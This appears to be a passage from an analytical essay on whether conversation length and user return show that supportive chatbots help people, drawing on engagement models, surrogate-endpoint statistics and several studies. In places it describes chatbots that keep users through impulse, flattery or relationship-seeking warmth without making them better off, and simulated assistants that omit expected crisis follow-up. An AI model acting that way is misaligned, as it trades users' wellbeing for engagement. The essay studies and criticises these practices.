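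- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the considered self still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item makes the impulsive self go straight on to the next one, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. At first the person gains *v* − *W* from each item, and this lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. After that, only impulse keeps them there, for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs them *W* and gives them nothing. This gives:

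expected length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The same model can describe a chatbot if each reply counts as an item. The figures below are invented, with *W* set to 1.

| Version | *v* | *q* | *p* | Length | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Some added pull | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3 | 3 |
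| As much pull as users will bear | 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 0 |
| Slower help | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| More worth discussing | 3 | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

Three of these versions produce six-reply conversations, but their value to the user ranges from 0 to 12. A developer who started with the original and tried to lengthen conversations could end up with any of the three and could not tell which one from conversation length.

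If the developer can change only moreishness, conversations get longer until *p* reaches 0.8. Just beyond that point, a visit does people more harm than good, so they stop coming. The version with the longest conversations therefore leaves people no better off than if they had never visited. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds whenever only moreishness changes.

They also prove that if the most engaging version is worse for users than the best one, it must either be more moreish or offer less value per item over a longer time. The slower version in the table keeps people longer because it takes longer to help them, so removing flattery or cliffhangers would not fix it. If no item is very moreish and all items have similar value, maximising engagement works nearly as well as maximising value to the user.

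The model fits a feed of videos better than a conversation because it assumes that items are independent, whereas a chatbot's tenth reply builds on the first nine. Value, as the model defines it, also differs from lasting benefit. On reflection, a user might prefer a chatbot that always takes their side, and that would count as a success under the model.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that one way to find out why people keep using a product is to insert breaks. People who are still getting something from a visit will mostly carry on afterwards, while those held by impulse have a chance to leave. If many leave, the product is probably moreish. A developer that already shows break reminders could compare how many people leave at them in different versions of its product.

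### Whether return corrects for pull

People decide whether to return more deliberately than they decide whether to keep talking, so return should be a better guide to benefit than conversation length. A chatbot that keeps someone up until two in the morning may lengthen that conversation but lose the user by the end of the month. On this view, developers went wrong by optimising over too short a period. Kleinberg and colleagues support part of this argument by recommending tracking how many people visit at all. If visits get longer while the number of visitors falls, people are probably staying longer on impulse.

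Even in their model, however, the user in the table keeps coming back as the value of a visit falls from 4 at *p* = 0 to 0 at *p* = 0.8, because a visit is still worth something until then. A developer can infer from the user's return that the chatbot is better than nothing, but not that it has become much worse.

People also differ in what else they could be doing. With *v* = 3 and *q* = 0.5, someone whose alternatives are worth 2 stops visiting once *p* passes 0.5, while someone whose alternatives are worth 0.5 stays until *p* reaches 0.91. If the difference is that one has friends to see and the other does not, the lonelier person will leave last. A falling number of visitors could warn the developer that sociable users were leaving, but return would be a poor safeguard for the lonely users who remained.

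How soon users return may not be independent of conversation length either. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that people on a recommendation platform came back about 2.7 hours sooner after sessions of more than 20 minutes than after shorter ones. This may only be because keen users both stay longer and return sooner, and the Chai results show that the two measures can respond quite differently to training. But if the same habit produces long sessions and quick returns, one measure cannot be used to check the other.

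Habit is the most serious problem for the argument. In the model, users do not change, but Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that habit formation may play a major role in overuse. If using a chatbot makes someone want it more, they come back partly because they used it before, and their return is no longer a fresh judgement of its value.

Loyalty to GPT-4o shows how hard it is to tell benefit from attachment. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, about 100,000 people by Fortune's estimate (2026). Many protested, partly because they found its successor cold. The model may have helped them, or they may have become attached to it, and their daily use fits both explanations.

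*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the best test so far. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of five versions of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or government policy. They created the versions by adjusting the model's internal activity, and these ranged from cold and formal to warm and "relationship-seeking". The relationship-seeking versions expressed emotions, talked about themselves and showed interest in a bond.

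In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 0-to-100 scale. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and at the end of the month they were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional health was no better than that of people who had used the colder versions (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, margin of error 0.05), and their social health did not clearly differ. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

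Kirk and colleagues also classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they grew sadder at partings while liking the chatbot less. About a quarter of people would have fallen into this group if the two ratings had drifted up or down at random, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. The comparison between versions is more informative. The relationship-seeking ones put about one more person in every 23 into the group.

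The researchers scheduled the conversations, so the trial couldn't show whether people would have come back unprompted, only whether they wanted AI companionship. Four weeks may also be too short for people to tire of a chatbot. Even so, the trial partly supports measuring over longer periods. A developer who asked people how engaging they found each version after a month, rather than after one conversation, would have seen most of the warmer versions' advantage disappear. But a developer who asked whether people wanted more AI companionship would still have favoured the warmer versions, even though they had not made anyone measurably better off.

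## What continuation can show when reasons and outcomes are measured too

Continuation is worth recording even though it can mislead. If half of an app's users stop coming back after an update, the developer should find out what changed, but shouldn't assume from the number alone that the change was for the worse. On the conditional view, continuation is a reason to investigate, and developers can trust it as a proxy for benefit only where they have checked it against outcomes.

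*Analysis of the Emails From the Dutch Web-Based Intervention "Alcohol de Baas"* looks for early signs of dropout in an online programme for alcohol problems. The researchers had only a record of who left, and they call this measure of dropout rather crude because some clients may have disliked the programme, some may have been in crisis, and others may have left because they had already benefited. They recommend that future studies have counsellors and clients label more of the data.

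### A version that keeps more users and helps fewer

Developers can easily check continuation against outcomes in the wrong way. Suppose a developer randomly assigns 2,000 new users to two versions of a chatbot. Later, it counts who still uses the chatbot and finds out whether each person, including those who left, has been helped.

| | Continued | Helped, of those who continued | Left | Helped, of those who left | Helped overall |
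|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 300 | 240 (80%) | 700 | 490 (70%) | 730 (73%) |
| Version B | 600 | 390 (65%) | 400 | 200 (50%) | 590 (59%) |

Version B kept twice as many users as version A but helped 140 fewer people. Within each version, though, people who continued did better than people who left, by 10 percentage points in A and 15 in B, so an analyst who studied either version alone would probably advise the developer to keep more users.

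If A and B had differed only in continuation, B would have helped slightly more people than A. With A's success rates and B's continuation rate, B would have helped 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 70%, or 76%, of people. The actual figure was 17 points lower because B had worse results among both continuers and leavers.

Some of the people who continued with B would have left A, so the 80% and the 65% describe different kinds of people. The difference between those figures therefore does not mean that B harmed the people who continued. The overall figures are a fair comparison because the developer assigned people to versions at random.

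Two thirds of the people A helped had left by the time the developer counted, so a survey of only current users would have missed them.

### What statisticians require of a proxy

Medical statisticians have tried to specify when a proxy can replace the outcome that matters. *Informed decision‐making* gives the definition that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989, in which a test for a difference on the surrogate must also be a valid test for a difference on the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists the four criteria that follow from it. For two versions of a chatbot, they are:

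1. The versions differ in how much they help people.
2. The versions differ in how many people continue.
3. Whether people continue is related to whether they benefit.
4. Once we know whether someone continued, knowing which version they used tells us nothing more about whether they benefited.

The two versions above meet the first three criteria but fail the last. Someone who continued with A had an 80% chance of having been helped, compared with 65% for someone who continued with B, so even among people who continued, the chance of benefit depended on the version.

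Few proxies could meet the last criterion, because it requires the proxy to account for a treatment's entire effect. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this standard very high and probably unrealistic. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes a later approach, which requires, among other things, that a treatment affect the outcome only where it also affects the proxy. Continuation could easily fail that requirement too, because better advice may help a user who would have left at the same point anyway.

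Statisticians can also estimate how much of an effect the proxy explains. *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* uses this measure:

share explained = 1 − (effect with the surrogate held constant) / (total effect)

Moving from B to A raises the share of people helped by 14 points. If continuation stayed at B's level, the rise would be 17 points, assuming A's continuers and leavers are comparable with B's. The share of this rise explained by continuation is therefore 1 − 17/14, or −0.21. A good surrogate has a share close to 1, and a negative share means the surrogate moved in the wrong direction.

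The surrogate paradox occurs when a proxy associated with better outcomes improves but the outcome itself gets worse, as it does between A and B. The drug for irregular heartbeats was a real case. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule the paradox out. Under each version, people with more continuation must do at least as well as people with less. The new version must not reduce continuation at any level. Among people with the same continuation, users of the new version must do at least as well as users of the old one. A developer can check the second condition in its logs but needs outcome data for the other two.

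*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that a treatment can improve the surrogate and harm the outcome even if the two are perfectly correlated. For example, users of one chatbot might gain exactly one point of wellbeing per message, while users of another gain the same amount per message but each lose a total of ten points to bad advice. Messages and benefit correlate perfectly within each chatbot. But if users average 20 messages with the first and 25 with the second, the average benefit is 20 points with the first and only 15 with the second.

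### How to run a validation study

A developer who wants to know whether continuation is a valid proxy for its own product could proceed as follows.

1. Choose one measure of continuation and one outcome in advance, such as return in the second week and loneliness at three months.
2. Randomly assign users to versions of the system.
3. Follow up people who leave as persistently as people who stay, and do it outside the app.
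4. Ask people who leave why they left, with answers that allow for success as well as failure.
5. Compare the versions on both continuation and the outcome.
6. Repeat the study after any training that uses continuation as a signal.

Choosing the measures in advance matters because researchers have measured the use of mental health apps in more than 40 ways, and a developer who tried them all would probably find one that correlated with better outcomes just by chance.

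Random assignment matters because people who use a product heavily differ from people who don't. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Participants broadly agreed that companies should expect bias when they use ordinary logs to estimate how early behaviour relates to later results. For instance, someone with a lot of free time will use a product more both now and in six months. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, methods that relied on such data sometimes got even the direction of the long-term effect wrong.

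Following up the leavers is the hardest step, but the comparison in the two-version example depends on it. If every continuing user answers the final survey but no leaver does, A could have helped between 24% and 94% of its users, and B between 39% and 79%, so the developer could not tell which was better. If 80% of leavers answer, and the same proportion of them report being helped as in the table, A's range narrows to 63.2–77.2% and B's to 55.0–63.0%. A is then better whatever happened to the leavers who did not answer. Such response rates are possible but expensive. The trial that paid people to give up AI assistants kept 74% of one group and 86% of the other.

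A single comparison tests continuation for only one pair of versions, so a general answer would require many comparisons. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) describes a statistical method for learning proxies from a company's past randomised tests. Sigerson and colleagues report that few platforms have enough long experiments to learn good proxies this way, and no supportive AI company has published a collection of such experiments.

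The last step is necessary because a marker can meet Prentice's criteria for one treatment and fail them for another. Continuation may track benefit when a developer shortens the chatbot's replies but not when the developer makes the chatbot more affectionate. Training can also favor replies that were too rare to affect the original test, as in the model of benefit and pull.

### Clues about why a conversation ended

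A validation study takes months, so developers would like clues from the conversations themselves. The simplest is whether the user says she is finished, which Fu and colleagues used to identify abrupt departures from Open Up. A developer could do the same with a chatbot and also record what the user says before leaving, since "I'll call her tomorrow" and "this is pointless" both signal that she is finished but suggest opposite results.

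Some people also say they are fine when they are not, so a cheerful goodbye is better evidence that the user meant to leave than that she had been helped.

Talkspace, an online therapy company, asks patients why they are cancelling or changing therapist. They can choose from a menu of reasons, including that the treatment was not helpful and that they met their goal or feel better. Patients know that their therapist cannot see the answer, so they have less reason to be polite.

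In *Taking a turn for the better*, Nguyen, Jung and colleagues (2024) used these answers to identify 817 therapies that patients had ended because they were dissatisfied with the therapist or the relationship. They compared these with 817 therapies in which the patient had not asked to leave. They did not assume that the second group was successful, because patients may stay for various reasons.

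To measure who steered the conversation, the researchers scored a message as redirecting it if the reply was much more likely as an answer to that message than as an answer to the same speaker's previous one. In the first three sessions, patients who later left dissatisfied redirected the conversation less than the others (average score 6.06, compared with 6.91). These patients did not detectably try to redirect it less often, which suggests that their therapists were less willing to follow. With a chatbot, the equivalent might be a user who keeps mentioning her sister while the chatbot keeps suggesting breathing exercises.

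This signal is a promising indicator of trouble, but the comparison left out patients who quit because they had met their goal, so it can't show whether the signal separates good departures from bad ones. Talkspace's exit menu would make it possible to test that.

### Recognising ruptures and repairs

An unresolved complaint is a more obvious bad sign. Adolescents who left therapy dissatisfied often had unrepaired ruptures with their therapists. To use this sign at scale, a developer would need software that can detect a rupture and whether the chatbot repaired it.

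For *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) wrote 21 short conversations between a user and a chatbot. Each contained one or two of 14 signs of rupture taken from a manual for rating therapy sessions. Three language models put every rupture in the correct one of six broad categories. Twenty-two mental health experts, who each read seven of the conversations, chose the correct category 73% of the time.

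The models' perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the correct answers also came from the manual. Experts who knew the manual's approach well scored 80%, compared with 64% for the rest. In one conversation, the user was supposed to be defensive, but all seven experts who read it thought she was giving minimal responses. One of the seven pointed out, about a different conversation, that short answers may be a sign of withdrawal in one person but normal for another. A developer would therefore do better to compare a user's replies with that user's earlier ones than with an average.

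The models were worse at repair. The experts rated the models' suggested replies as only moderately effective and found they often moved on to solving the problem too soon.

A scripted conversation cannot show whether a repair works, because the user never responds to the repair. *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (Chai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to play both the client and the counsellor. Each client has a hidden state that worsens when the counsellor does something that particular client finds hurtful, and the counsellor has to detect the change from the conversation alone. Across 228 sessions, the counsellor detected 57 of 59 major ruptures and 95 of 117 minor ones within two turns, and nearly all the major ruptures ended in repair.

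A rupture counted as repaired when the simulated client's hidden state returned to normal under rules the researchers had written, so the result shows that the simulation works as they intended. Twenty licensed therapists also rated a sample of the ruptures and repairs for plausibility and appropriateness, with averages from 3.5 to 3.7 out of 5. Chai and colleagues warn against applying their detection rates to real clients, who may hide their discontent better than simulated ones.

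### Bad timing and missing support

A conversation can also lack something important without any rupture or complaint. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) simulated long-term use of an assistant that remembers earlier conversations. The simulated users were based on chat histories donated by 22 people, and the study ran 14,256 simulations of 60 sessions each. In two thirds of the simulations, the user had a crisis halfway through, involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety.

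The researchers then judged whether the assistant's advice suited the user's stage of recovery. Advice was premature if, for example, the assistant pressed a user to make long-term plans while they were still shaken. It lagged if the assistant kept suggesting ways to calm down when the user was ready for more lasting help. In conversations about a crisis, 7.4% of advice was premature, compared with 2.3% in similar but calmer parts of the same simulations.

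Advice that the clinicians considered unproductive appeared in only about 2% of sessions. Omissions were much more common. When the user did not bring up the crisis again, 59% to 83% of sessions, depending on the type of crisis, lacked support that the clinicians expected. The assistant often did not follow up or help plan the next steps. A developer who looked only for complaints and harmful replies would have missed these omissions.

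Three mental health professionals helped develop the criteria, and reviewers found the simulated messages as true to the users' characters as real ones (88% for both). But Min and colleagues did not measure wellbeing or safety. Every simulated user also came back for all 60 sessions, so the simulations cannot show whether badly timed advice makes people leave.

### New problems and old ones

When people return, a developer can check whether they bring a new problem or an old one. Unmind, which makes the AI wellbeing coach Nova, asks in its article *From Crutch to Coach* whether Nova helps people build lasting capacity or only gets them through the moment. The related study, *From "Crutch" to Coach*, covers 14,293 sessions from 2025. Returning users continued with an earlier issue in 70.8% of sessions, which the researchers interpret as evidence of sustained coaching.

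That may be right, but returning to an old problem can also mean that the user is stuck. A woman who discusses her sister in four sessions may have moved from anger to planning a phone call, or she may have told the same story four times. If she raises a new problem instead, she may have settled the old one or given up on getting help with it. Recording whether she had tried anything since the last session, and how it went, would be more informative.

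The researchers also rated how deeply people explored their feelings. The rate of deep exploration was 6.5% for users with at least five sessions and 2.9% for users with only one. But the regular users had chosen to return, and if these figures count people rather than sessions, they also had more chances to reach that level. More complex concerns usually came up in only one session. The researchers attribute this to appropriate limits on what Nova handles, but some people with these concerns may have left because Nova could not help them.

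Expert psychotherapists' ratings of emotional depth agreed moderately to well with the software's. This supports the measure of depth, but the study reports no results on whether anyone's symptoms or life improved.

### Judging support by what people can do without it

Wang and colleagues propose looking for benefit outside the conversation. In their view, emotional support should preserve or strengthen a person's capacity to manage emotions, cope with problems, make decisions they endorse, and stay connected to other people. They treat frequency of use, session length and return as measures of exposure, like the dose of a drug, rather than benefit. They also recommend checking whether gains last when the person is not using the system, which would make data from users who leave some of the most useful evidence.

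In support, they argue that two systems could produce the same conversations and the same changes in mood, while one left people better able to cope afterwards and the other left them less able. No number of conversations would be enough to tell the two systems apart. This is a point of logic and does not establish that any real system weakens its users.

Wang and colleagues do not treat all reliance as harmful. They count a decision as the user's own if she freely sought or accepted the guidance, her own goals shaped it, and she evaluated it before acting. A user can rely on a chatbot without giving up control, for example by asking for help writing to her sister, explaining what she wants to say and rewriting the draft.

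They also compare people's capacities with what would be expected given their starting point and the stress they have faced since. Without this adjustment, good support would look bad if a user's father died during the study and his capacities declined as a result. A developer would then look for the system with the best results among those that keep reliance below a set maximum and autonomy and social connection above set minimums. A chatbot that cheered people up but replaced their friends could fail this test even if people used it often.

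Few researchers measure anything like this. Wang and colleagues sampled 91 papers, none of which measured any of the four capacities. Of the 60 that built or evaluated a system, 57 aimed mainly at relief. These counts come from an AI model's coding of titles and abstracts. Wang and colleagues have not tested their proposal on users, and they acknowledge that researchers still need to validate the measures in different cultures.

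The proposal could also undervalue comfort. Someone who is dying or newly bereaved may want company, and a chatbot that kept trying to build their coping skills would be tiresome. Wang and colleagues accept that acute or uncontrollable stress calls for validation and emotional support, so a fair evaluation would need to consider what the person was facing.

### Decisions that cannot wait for outcomes

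Measuring outcomes can burden users as well as developers. Min and colleagues point out that a check-in after a crisis could reduce the risk of relapse or be an unwanted reminder. Recording how people cope, make decisions and get on with their families also creates a privacy risk, which Wang and colleagues say requires explicit consent and collecting as little data as possible. Many people will not answer surveys at all. Only about one in five Open Up users completed the survey after a session, when the conversation was still fresh.

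Sampling reduces the burden considerably, because most users would never receive a survey. A developer needs about 1,500 answers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 65% in the share of people helped, whether the developer has ten thousand users or ten million.

The delay is harder to avoid. A developer that waits three months for results may have replaced both versions by then, so it needs an earlier signal. Technology companies' experience seems encouraging. Participants in a workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues agreed that short-term and long-term effects usually point in the same direction. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of cases.

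However, the long-term outcomes these companies care about are mostly business results, such as how many people still use the product. Their experience is therefore mainly evidence that early use predicts later use, and later use is much easier to predict than benefit. The exceptions are also concentrated in changes to content quality. When Facebook removed some of its protections against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. In an experiment, Microsoft gave some Bing users worse results, and they put more effort into their searches but gradually came back less. Changing how a chatbot answers someone in distress is a change in quality, so it is more like these exceptions than like a typical test.

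A developer can track continuation alongside exit reasons and complaints, and use a sudden change in any of them to decide which users to ask and which conversations to review. How quickly to act depends on the service. A crisis line should respond at once when someone goes silent, because a needless check does little harm compared with missing someone in danger. A companion app that messaged everyone who stopped using it would also disturb people who no longer needed it, and the messages themselves would raise its return rate.
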